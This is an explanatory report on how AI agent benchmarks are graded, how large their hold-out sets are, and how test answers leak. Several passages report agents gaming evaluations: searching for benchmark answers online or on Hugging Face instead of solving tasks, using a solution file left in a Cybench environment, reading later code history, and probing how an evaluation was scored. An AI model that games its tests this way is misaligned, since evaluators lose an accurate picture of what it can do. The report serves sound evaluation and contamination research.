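# Hold-out sets, grading and cost in AI agent benchmarks

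## How an agent benchmark turns runs into a score

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a grading procedure that together measure how well AI agents do practical work, such as repairing software, finding facts on the web or changing a customer's booking. An agent here is a language model working through a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and control code that let the model take many steps, run programs and read the results. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence of progress, and companies use them to decide which agent to buy.

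Agent benchmarks work in much the same way. The benchmark's software gives the agent a task and an environment, such as a web browser, a copy of a code repository or a simulated airline database. The agent acts until it finishes or hits a limit. A grader, often a short program, then checks the agent's answer or the changed environment and records success or failure. A rollout is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a run is one pass through all the tasks. The score is the share of rollouts in the run that the grader marked as successes.

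### One task from prompt to mark

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of general-purpose assistants, is a simple example of the procedure. It contains 466 questions that people find easy but tedious, each with a single short factual answer. It sorts them by roughly how many steps and tools a human needed, with 146 questions at level 1, 245 at level 2 and 75 at level 3.

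One level 1 question concerns a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018. The agent has to report the trial's actual enrolment, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is 90. The annotator who wrote the question needed eight steps and eight minutes, mostly to search the site, check the trial's dates and switch to the view that lists enrolment.

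An agent takes similar steps through tool calls. The scaffold sends the model the question and a standing instruction to report its thoughts and finish with the answer in a fixed format. The model replies with a request to search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the conversation, and the model's next request depends on those results. When the model writes an answer, the grader normalises both it and the reference answer, then compares them.

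Only the final answer in the rollout affects the score. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard*, the official ranking, requires only a task identifier and an answer for each question, and including the reasoning is optional. An agent that guessed 90 gets the same credit as one that found it on the right page.

The reference answers therefore need careful checking. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators independently answer each of the 623 draft questions. About 68% of the questions were valid as written, and the team repaired or dropped the rest. The annotators' 92% success rate on the valid questions became GAIA's human score.

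The GAIA team released 166 questions with answers, for developers to practise on, and 300 with the answers withheld. Those 300 answers are a hold-out set, meaning tasks or answers kept from agent developers and used only for testing. (The version in circulation has 165 validation and 301 test questions, according to *SCOPE* (2025), a paper on improving agents' prompts.) The test questions are public, so anyone can run an agent on them, but only the leaderboard's operators can mark the result. When GAIA appeared, GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The top entry on the test set, from June 2026, scored 93.36%.

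### Why agent tests differ from question sets

A language model can answer a multiple-choice question in one call, and grading the answer can mean comparing one letter with a key. Agent rollouts are far longer. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 rollouts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from open-source software projects. They contained 1.88 million tool calls and 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), an average of about 31 calls and 426,000 tokens per rollout. Small early differences can grow over rollouts this long. Two rollouts by the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

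A task can usually be solved in more than one way. Some models without a browser solved GAIA questions for which the annotators had needed the web, mostly because they had memorised the relevant facts. Grading only the final result avoids penalising a route that nobody foresaw, but it cannot distinguish an ingenious route from an illegitimate one.

The environment may also change after the benchmark's release. GAIA's makers chose sources that they expected to last, but still predicted that the benchmark would decay. In *GAIA-Verified* (July 2026), the Hugging Face user anivenu audited the 165 released tasks and judged 27 (16.4%) defective. A few reference answers had been wrong from the start, but more often the web had changed or the question, read literally, led to a different answer. The audit is one person's work, though it includes evidence for every verdict. Zhu, Jin and colleagues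 (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend freezing the environment at release. For GAIA, that would mean giving up the open web, which was a large part of the benchmark's purpose.

Agent benchmarks also tend to be small. GAIA has 466 questions and SWE-bench Verified has 500, while MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test, has close to 15,000. This is partly because agent tasks take a lot of work to write. A GAIA question took about two hours of annotator time, including checks. Running the tasks is expensive too. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 rollouts across nine benchmarks, or roughly $1.84 per rollout. At that rate, one run through 15,000 tasks would cost nearly $28,000.

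### What can go wrong between ability and mark

Zhu and colleagues give two conditions for inferring an agent's ability from its benchmark score. Outcome validity holds when the grader returns "success" if and only if the agent did the task. For the *H. pylori* question, an answer of 90 must pass and every other number must fail. Task validity holds when an agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test, which for this question is finding and reading the right record.

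Outcome validity fails when a grader marks a wrong result right (a false accept) or a right result wrong (a false reject). SWE-bench Verified grades an agent's repair by running software tests, but a repair can pass them all without fixing the bug. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found such false accepts on 5.2% of the tasks. OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer use, produced false rejects because some of its graders looked for particular elements in the code of live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section broke, and one agent's measured score came out 28 points too low.

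Poor task validity is easier to overlook, because the grading can look sensible. The airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct final state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent can pass them by doing nothing, without knowing any ticketing rules. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The two conditions overlap here, because Zhu and colleagues use the case as their example of poor task validity but also fault the grader for accepting such a trivial final state.

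### The standard error of a score

Suppose the grader makes no mistakes. The score is still an estimate, because a different few hundred tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible tasks. If an agent gets a fraction $p$ of $n$ tasks right, and the marks are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is

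$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 300 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/300} = 0.029$, or 2.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 44% to 56%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks, or 1,200.

The error shrinks as scores approach 0 or 100%. For a score of 93.36% on GAIA's 300 or so withheld questions, it is about 1.4 points, which gives an interval of roughly 90.5% to 96.2%. The human score of 92% falls within that interval, so the leading entry's margin over people could be due to chance.

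The difference between two agents' scores is subject to the error in both. On Princeton University's *HAL*, an independent leaderboard whose GAIA results come from the 165 released questions, the top two GAIA entries scored 74.5% and 70.9%, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the two sets of marks were independent, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{3.4^2 + 3.5^2}$, or 4.9 points, more than the 3.6-point gap. Miller recommends using the question-by-question differences, because the same questions tend to be hard for different agents. With an assumed correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of marks, the error would fall to about 3.5 points, which is still too large to settle the order of the top two.

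The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws. It can greatly understate the error when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage of text. On one reading test, Miller found that the correct error was three times what the formula gave. Several bugs from the same code repository could cause the same problem.

It is tempting to deal with all this by running the agent again. That helps, but only up to a point, because the variance of a score has two parts. One comes from luck within each attempt and the other from which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. Miller's worked example assumes that the agent's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across tasks. With $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks, the variance of the average score is then

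$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6K}\right)$$

For 300 tasks and one attempt each, this gives the same 2.9 points as before. Four attempts per task reduce the error to 2.0 points. Even unlimited attempts would leave an error of 1.7 points, because the $1/12$ comes from the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the same split for agents in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* and add that no number of attempts can correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

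Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent ten times on the same 500 tasks, and each agent's best and worst runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. Miller's formula gives a larger figure, 2.1 points, because it also covers the choice of tasks, which stayed fixed across the ten runs. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero did not remove the variation. A developer who publishes the best of several runs will overstate the agent's typical score, and GAIA's leaderboard shows only the best run for the GAIA team's own entries.

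### Three questions to ask of any score

A standard error accounts only for chance variation. To judge a score, a reader first needs to know whether the agent had seen the test. Contamination occurs when test answers reach an agent through its training data, its scaffold or the web. If the agent has a browser, this can happen during the test as well as before it. A post on GAIA's discussion page, *Bing Search has indexed some validation-set answers*, describes search results that displayed a GAIA question with its answer. Kapoor and colleagues found in their rollout logs that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. A grader may be correct to mark a copied answer right, but task validity fails because copying takes none of the ability the question was written to test.

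An automatic grader can lower an agent's score by rejecting correct results. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the computations in published research, the best result on Princeton University's leaderboard is 77.8% by the automatic grader and 95.5% after people marked the results by hand. Repeating the runs would not have closed this gap of about 18 points, because a grader that rejects a correct result will generally reject it again.

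The last consideration is cost. On the same leaderboard, one agent scored 74.5% on GAIA for $178, while another scored 68.5% for $562. A ranking by accuracy alone would hide this difference in spending. Spending more can also raise a score without any change to the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues tested an agent that solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt and 52.9% when success in any of five attempts counted. Using those extra successes in practice requires a way to recognise which attempt worked, and can cost up to five times as much.

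## Deciding what to hold out and how many tasks to keep

Most agent benchmarks publish their tasks, and most have only a few hundred. This makes it easy for developers to overfit, which means making changes that raise the score on those tasks but don't help with new tasks of the same kind. They can do this unintentionally by reading the failed rollouts, adding instructions to the prompt, and keeping whichever ones raise the score when they rerun the benchmark. Some of those instructions will help only on the benchmark's own tasks.

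Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, consider overfitting agents to benchmark tasks a much more serious problem than contaminated training data. A model may not remember a test question from its training data, but a developer can write knowledge of the tasks directly into the scaffold, which is ordinary code. In the extreme case, the agent is a lookup table. A table with 165 rows would score 100% on GAIA's released questions without calling a language model.

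Some of this tuning is now automatic. A model reads the rollouts, rewrites the scaffold (often called a "harness"), tests the new version and repeats. As *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) points out, some researchers tune a scaffold on a benchmark's tasks and then report its final score on the same benchmark. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. Across three models, the tuned scaffolds averaged 63.2% on the 34 test tasks, the same as the original scaffold.

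That result is consistent with overfitting but is weak evidence for it. When the team tuned and tested on all 89 tasks, single-attempt success rose by only 2.1 points, so there was little improvement that could have disappeared. With 34 tasks, the standard error of a single run is about 8 points, so a real improvement of 2 points would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Four levels of generality

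The usual remedy is a hold-out set, but its designers have to decide how far it should differ from the public tasks. Kapoor and colleagues' answer is that the more general the agent's intended use, the greater the difference should be. They distinguish four levels:

- A distribution-specific benchmark covers one task under fixed conditions, such as US grade-school maths problems. New problems of the same kind are enough.
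- A task-specific benchmark also covers one task, such as booking a flight, but the agent should still cope when conditions change. The held-out samples should include such changes, for example a booking site with a new layout.
- A domain-general benchmark is about any task in a domain such as web browsing, so it needs whole tasks that developers have not seen.
- A general-purpose benchmark spans several domains and needs to hold out whole domains.

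Kapoor and colleagues classified 17 agent benchmarks and checked each for a hold-out at the right level. They gave credit for a stated plan to create one.

| Level | What to hold out | Had or planned a suitable hold-out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 | Jericho: separate text games for training and testing |
| Task-specific | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 | WebShop: a further test on real shopping sites |
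| Domain-general | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | Mind2Web: two categories of website held out |
| General-purpose | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | None |

Only five of the 17 benchmarks passed. Kapoor and colleagues count seven with no hold-out and no plan for one, although their notes on individual benchmarks record that the developers of two of the seven, MINT and τ-bench, planned to add new tasks. The remaining five of the 17 had hold-outs that were too close to the public tasks. One of these is GAIA, a general-purpose benchmark, and it is unclear whether its 300 withheld questions differ in kind from the released ones.

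These ratings involve judgement because benchmark developers often did not specify a level, so Kapoor and colleagues made their best guess. They count ScienceWorld, a simulation of elementary-school science, as task-specific and accept its hold-out because the objects and starting locations are new. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the same hold-out as too similar to the training tasks, since both come from the same ten topics. That paper instead uses the easier groups of tasks for training and the harder ones for testing. This makes the test tasks less similar to the training tasks, but a low score could then reflect difficulty as well as novelty.

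### The STeP agent on WebArena

WebArena tests agents on 812 tasks across copies of six websites, including GitLab, Reddit and an online shop. In mid-2024, an agent called STeP led the leaderboard with 35.8%. That was more than double the score of the best baseline from WebArena's developers and over 10 points ahead of the next entry.

*SteP* (Sodhi, Branavan and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of 14 "policies", each a prompt with instructions and examples for one kind of subtask. The policies can call one another. To write them, the team grouped WebArena's task templates by the steps they required. A template is a pattern, such as "show the most recent order with this status", that yields several tasks when filled in. The policy for searching orders serves six templates, or 30 tasks, and the whole library covers at least 50 of the 170 templates. The policies covered more of the templates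 on Reddit and the shopping site, and the gains were largest on those two sites. Success on Reddit rose from 11% to 59%.

Kapoor and colleagues object that such policies are brittle. For instance, STeP reaches a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address. This would stop working if the site changed its address format. An agent may call policies dozens of times in one task, so small risks add up. If each call had a 2% chance of failing after a redesign, an agent that made 24 calls would complete them all only 62% of the time.

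A hold-out of unseen sites would have exposed the problem more directly, because none of the site-specific policies would apply. Kapoor and colleagues predict that STeP's accuracy would then be "drastically lower". The limitations that Sodhi and colleagues list support this untested prediction. They say that for every new domain, somebody has to identify the common subtasks and write policies for them.

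In STeP's defense, its developers wanted to build policies that combine to accomplish tasks known in advance, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that the design makes sense for that. A company automating chores on its own website would be right to write down how the site works. The score also doesn't come from site knowledge alone, because splitting that knowledge into policies evidently helped. In Sodhi and colleagues' tests on 804 of the tasks, STeP scored 33.5%, while an agent with the policies' instructions and examples in a single prompt of up to 8,000 tokens scored 23%.

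The mistake is to read the leaderboard as a guide to how agents would do on other websites. Kapoor and colleagues hold benchmark developers responsible for preventing it, since designing one test without shortcuts is easier than inspecting every agent for them. (The 35.8% is itself doubtful. They found failed tasks marked as solved in STeP's logs, and posting limits on the Reddit copy that affected 30 of its 129 tasks.)

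Unseen tasks can still share a shortcut with the public ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, give an example from OfficeQA, which asks questions about US Treasury bulletins. In its documents, 95.2% of the statements of units are followed on the next line by a table, so a scaffold can learn to look for units just above the table. That rule works equally well on held-out questions from the same documents. To test for such shortcuts, they propose keeping the tasks and changing how the benchmark presents them. On 21 held-out tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2, changing the layout of the issues and the order of fields in tool output cut an automatically tuned scaffold's gain from 8.57 points to 3.81. This loss is equivalent to one task in 21, so it is weak evidence. Their synthetic benchmark, Syn-Ledger, gives a clearer result. With its known shortcuts removed, a scaffold they had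 tuned to survive such changes scored 38.3%, against 18.3% for one tuned by an existing method.

### How many tasks a hold-out needs

The number of tasks depends on how precise the score has to be. If $m$ is the margin of error at 95% confidence, the standard-error formula for independent tasks can be turned round to give

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a score near 50%, a margin of 5 points takes 385 tasks and a margin of 3 points takes 1,068.

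Comparing two agents takes more. Suppose the test should detect a true difference of $\delta$ with 80% probability, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference where there is none. Miller shows that, with $K$ attempts by each agent at each task, the number of tasks required is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two agents' chances of success varies from task to task, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the luck in each agent's attempts. Miller's example assumes no luck, sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9 and gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference. The 1/9 is a slip, because the stated assumptions (chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with a correlation of 0.5 between the agents) give 1/12 and therefore 727 questions. For agents, ignoring luck matters far more than this slip. The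 table uses 1/12 for $\omega^2$ and 1/6 for each agent's luck, which follows from the same even spread.

| Purpose | 5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of error, score near 50% | 385 tasks | 1,068 tasks |
| Margin of error, score near 90% | 139 tasks | 385 tasks |
| Difference between two agents, one attempt per task | 1,309 tasks | 3,634 tasks |
| Difference between two agents, four attempts per task | 524 tasks | 1,454 tasks |

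A benchmark needs fewer tasks if agents attempt each one several times. To detect a 3-point difference, going from one attempt per task to four reduces the number of tasks needed by 2,180. At GAIA's two hours per question, that saves about 4,400 hours of writing. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's $1.84 per rollout, the extra attempts add about $4,000 to the cost of testing each agent. Extra attempts don't reduce the error from the choice of tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent, but that estimate holds only for a fixed set of tasks.

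Actual benchmarks fall well short of these numbers. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the nine benchmarks on Princeton's leaderboard, which have between 33 and 307 tasks. For a score of 50%, the margin of error is 17 percentage points on the smallest benchmark and 5.6 on the largest. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA and OSWorld among influential benchmarks that report scores without confidence intervals.

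A hold-out set can be properly separate from the training tasks and still be too small. *DarwinX* (2026) tuned an agent's scaffold automatically on 94 tasks and tested it on 41 others that had played no part in the tuning. The tuned agent solved 28 of the 41 and the original solved 25, a gain of 7.3 points. Even if the tuned agent solved every task the original did plus three more, a sign test gives a 25% probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance. The method also gained three tasks with a different model, which is mildly encouraging, but that test used the same 41 tasks.

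### Tasks from the same site or repository

These numbers are too low when several tasks come from one website, because an agent that cannot work the site's search box will fail every task that needs it. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

where $b$ is the number of tasks from each source and $\rho$ is the correlation between the marks on two tasks from the same source. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks they are worth.

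Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated $\rho$ from 129 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 repositories. The median was only 0.034, but a small correlation matters when each repository supplies many tasks. At that correlation, a hold-out of 300 tasks, with 50 from each of six repositories, has a design effect of 2.67. It is equivalent to about 113 independent tasks, and the margin on a score of 50% grows from 5.7 points to 9.2. If the 300 tasks came from 60 repositories, five from each, they would be equivalent to about 264 independent tasks, and the margin would be 6.0 points. Qiu also measured the effect directly and found that 40 SWE-bench tasks from two repositories were about as informative as 26 chosen at random.

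Tasks built from a shared template can be much more alike. On GSM-Symbolic, a set of maths problems generated from templates, Qiu found a correlation of about 0.74 between problems from the same template. Scores on 100 problems from ten templates had a standard deviation of 9.2 points, compared with 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates. Web benchmarks often use templates too. WebArena has almost five tasks per template, and *WebChoreArena* (2025), a harder benchmark on most of the same sites, has about 4.5. If tasks from the same WebArena template were as strongly correlated as the maths problems, its 812 tasks would provide only about as much information as 210 independent tasks.

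Templates also undermine a random split. If a benchmark has five tasks per template and developers hold out half the tasks at random, about 94% of the held-out tasks will share a template with at least one public task. Developers can avoid this by keeping all tasks from a template on the same side of the split.

How much clustering matters depends on what the score is for. If only the 12 repositories in SWE-bench Verified are of interest, they are the whole population, and spreading tasks evenly over most of them is slightly better than choosing tasks at random. Much of the repository effect also reflects differences in task difficulty. After Qiu adjusted for difficulty, the median correlation fell to 0.012. Weighting the results to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty cut the standard deviation for 40 tasks to about 5.5 points, compared with 7.1 points for 40 random tasks without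 weighting.

The number of sites or repositories in a benchmark limits what it can show about new ones. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) reports that one version of a coding agent solved 17.2 percentage points more tasks than another on SWE-bench Verified. When the two were compared by repository, the better version was ahead in six and tied in five, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.0625). On SWE-bench Pro the gain was smaller, at 13.0 points, but it appeared in all 11 repositories and was clearly significant.

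This is a problem for domain-general benchmarks. Holding out two of WebArena's six sites would test what Kapoor and colleagues want tested and might leave a couple of hundred tasks in the hold-out, but two sites are a small sample, and adding more tasks on them would not help much. Hardy and colleagues found something similar when they studied how reliably a benchmark ranks the underlying models, regardless of scaffold. On their scale from 0 to 1, unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75.

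### Hold-outs in 2025 and 2026

No comparable survey seems to have followed the one of 17 benchmarks, so we don't know what share of new benchmarks have a suitable hold-out. Some hold out more than random samples. For example, SWE-bench Pro (2025) divides its tasks into three sets from different repositories, and only one set is public. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends splitting by environment as well as by task, ideally with different websites in the test set.

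In much of the 2026 work on tuning agents, researchers make their own hold-out from a public benchmark, but how far they separate it from the tuning tasks varies. *HarnessCompass* (2026) tunes on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tests on the other 450. Testing on 450 tasks would give a margin of error of about 4.6 points if the tasks were independent, but a random split leaves the same repositories on both sides. *AutoSaddler* (2026) splits SWE-bench Pro by repository, tuning on one, choosing between versions on two more and testing on another three. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) goes furthest, testing on held-out tasks from each training benchmark and on five other benchmarks that it did not use in the first stage of tuning.

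These home-made splits are better than tuning and testing on the same tasks because they catch overfitting within a study. But each team chooses its own split, so scores from different papers are not comparable. The held-out tasks also remain public, so the underlying models may have been trained on them before any scaffold was tuned.

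## Keeping the held-out answers private

A hold-out only works while its answers stay out of the agent's reach. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort leaks by the defence that each kind gets past. By their count, a private test set stops only one kind of the five:

- Direct: the training data include the task itself, in any wording. Withholding the task prevents this.
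- Derivative: the training data include the material behind the task. This would happen with a private medical benchmark written from published case reports.
- Temporal: the training data include the outcome that the task asks about, so a forecasting question becomes a test of memory.
- Distributional: the task is new, but its pattern is so common in the training data that the model can skip the intended reasoning.
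- Acquired: the agent gets the answer during the test.

Whether an agent obtains a benchmark's held-out answers depends on the run. For example, an agent with a browser may find answers that an agent without one would not. Angulo and colleagues therefore want whoever publishes a score to report whether the agent obtained answers, because a benchmark's developers can't vouch for other people's runs.

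### Leak routes and defences

Someone building a benchmark can start from the places an answer might come from.

| Route | Main defences | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Keep the answers on a server, or seal the tasks too; add a canary string; write new tasks or buy private code | Source material and reworded copies |
| Web search during the test | Block sites, or allow only listed ones; read the logs | Copies on sites that nobody thought to block |
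| Examples in the scaffold | Compare them with the test tasks before the first run | Hints reworded as general advice |
| Files in the environment | Delete solution files and later code history | Files that nobody thought to check |
| Access by a sponsor or model provider | Withhold some tasks from the sponsor; sign agreements on data retention | Breaches that outsiders cannot see |
| Published logs | Encrypt them | Misuse by people who have the password |

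Keeping only the answers on a private server, as GAIA does, is the weakest form of secrecy, because anyone can work them out from the public questions. The annotator needed eight minutes for the *H. pylori* question. At that rate, one person would need 40 hours to answer all 300 questions whose answers are withheld. Many of the questions are harder than that one, but a company could still afford the work. Benchmarks can prevent this by keeping the tasks private too.

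A canary string is a unique line of random characters that developers put in a benchmark's files. AI companies can then drop any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can recite the string has probably seen the files. The string keeps tasks out of training data only if companies filter for it and everyone who copies the tasks copies the string too. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several routes that could bypass it, including blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups. The paper also lists deliberate training on test items to climb a leaderboard, which a canary string can't prevent.

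Logs need protection because they contain the tasks and often the answers. Encrypting them before publication prevents web crawlers from collecting readable text but still lets researchers with the password check the runs.

### Leaks from the scaffold and the environment

The official code for τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, includes a scaffold that puts worked examples in the agent's prompt. Kapoor and colleagues used it for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and spent about $1,000 on runs before discovering that the file of examples contained tasks from the test set. They discarded every result from that scaffold. Scores that other people got with the same scaffold and examples are also suspect.

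They found the leak by searching the logs with Docent, a tool that uses language models to find particular behaviour in rollouts. They could not have found it from the scores alone. A simpler check could have found it before they spent anything, because the leaked material was actual test tasks and a program can compare two files for matching text in seconds.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, found a similar mistake in a test environment. Its agents were attempting Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles whose answers are secret strings called flags. Someone had accidentally left one solution in a configuration file that the agents could open, and the agents had found it.

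The way coding benchmarks are built makes them prone to this problem. Each SWE-bench task is a real bug that somebody later fixed, so a carelessly made copy of the repository can include the fix in its version history. CAISI saw Claude Opus 4 reading later changes in that history, but never the fix for the bug it was working on. The remedy is to delete everything in the history after the date of the bug. Angulo and colleagues cite work in which restricting access to later changes lowered agents' measured performance.

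### Answers found online during the test

Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent working on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, came across the reference answer, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in papers on arXiv. This was possible because the leaderboard uses AssistantBench's publicly released questions.

CAISI also found few cases when it searched its own logs. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that agents succeeded by using leaked solutions in at least 0.3% of Cybench logs and 0.1% of SWE-bench Verified logs. On Cybench, GPT-5 found write-ups of the puzzles online in three cases and its predecessor, o3, in one. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code it was supposed to repair. The search tool may have missed other cases. The models date from 2025, and only the more capable ones found Cybench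 answers this way, so newer agents may do it more often, but four cases are too few to establish a trend.

Older question sets are much more exposed. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's web research agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six sets of mostly medical questions. A model judge then checked whether the pages the agent visited gave away the answer.

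| Question set | Questions | Agent found the answer online |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, selected questions | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

It is less clear how much these finds raise a score. Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation on Humanity's Last Exam at up to 4%. That appears to be the difference between the agent's score of 24.8% on all 149 questions and its score of 20.8% on the 77 for which its searches found no suspicious sites. The standard error of the 77-question score is 4.6 percentage points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

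On MedMCQA, which has more data, the agent was right on 97.5% of the 324 questions for which it found the answer, compared with 90.2% of those for which no suspicious site came up. If that gap held for all 507 leaked questions, the leak would add just under 2 points to the overall score. If the agent would have scored only 72.5% without the leak, as it did with search turned off, the leak would add about 6 points. Both estimates are uncertain because the groups of questions differ in difficulty. When the agent found a question online without its answer, it was right only 62% of the time, probably because it searched longest on the questions it had trouble with.

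Exposure also varies between agents. Google's Gemini Deep Research agent visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 2.7% of the full set. This difference supports Angulo and colleagues' argument for reporting leaks for each run.

Blocking Hugging Face alone would not have been enough. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Tongyi abandoned its own reasoning after finding the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site. Medical exam questions also circulate on forums and revision sites, and no list of blocked sites can cover them all. It is safer to allow access only to approved sites, and safer still to cut off the internet entirely.

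According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow agents to install software packages and visit a short list of sites. These limits may cause the tests to understate what agents can do at work, because agents had mostly used the internet for legitimate purposes, such as installing packages and reading documentation. Where a benchmark depends on the open web, as GAIA does, testers have to read the logs and mark copied answers as failures.

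Telling the agent not to look up answers is no substitute for isolating it from them. Angulo and colleagues do not count such instructions as a control, because the test would then depend on whether the system being tested obeys them. CAISI puts rules in its prompts, partly so that every model gets the same ones, but recommends checking the logs for violations. Even isolation needs monitoring. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR found that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had tried to find out how it was scored.

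Few published scores come with this information. Angulo and colleagues examined 38 model reports, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. In 21 of these, the system had some way to obtain answers during the test, and only one of those 21 documents fully described the controls against doing so. The exact count is uncertain because the two people coding the documents often disagreed about when the question applied.

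### SWE-bench Pro: licences and purchased code

SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark from the company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks in three sets. As Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe them, the sets differ in who can see the tasks and where the code came from:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. Anyone can download them.
- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps these private, to check later for overfitting to the public set.
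- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that Scale AI bought from startups. It publishes the results but cannot release the code for legal reasons.

All the open-source repositories have "copyleft" licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share that software on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to deter AI companies from training on the code. That is reasonable, but the code is still on the public web, and outsiders cannot check what a company trained on.

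The held-out set's task descriptions are private, but they come from changes that programmers made in public repositories. This weakens the set, because a model could have learned the fix without seeing the task. Angulo and colleagues call this a derivative leak. An agent with web access might also find the fix during the test.

The commercial set closes both routes because its source code was never public, but it opens a smaller one. Deng and colleagues tested proprietary models on it, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which meant sending the tasks, and whatever code the agents read, to the companies that run those models.

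### ARC Prize: why a set becomes "semi-private"

The nonprofit ARC Prize calls tasks exposed in this way "semi-private". It runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and, in the latest version, games. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has public, semi-private and private evaluation sets of 120 tasks each.

ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. It keeps the reference answers private but sends the puzzles to the companies' servers. A company that kept the puzzles could have people solve them and then train on the results. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to retain no data, but acknowledges that some leakage is possible over time. It therefore releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of exposure.

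The private set is for ARC Prize's competition, and only a few trusted parties have access to it. Sponsors, including AI companies, get no access to either hidden set.

ARC Prize turns off web search because an agent's queries could reveal its private puzzles to the web. The research organisation Epoch AI let models search when it tested several of them on its own private maths problems in 2025. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that the problems were not public and that looking up papers was allowed. A search is unlikely to find the answers to tasks that have never been public, but ARC Prize's concern still applies, because a query that quotes a task passes it to the search company.

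### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard maths problems, which models attempt by reasoning and running Python code. Epoch announced it in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had funded it until OpenAI announced its o3 model the following month. The extent of OpenAI's access became public later.

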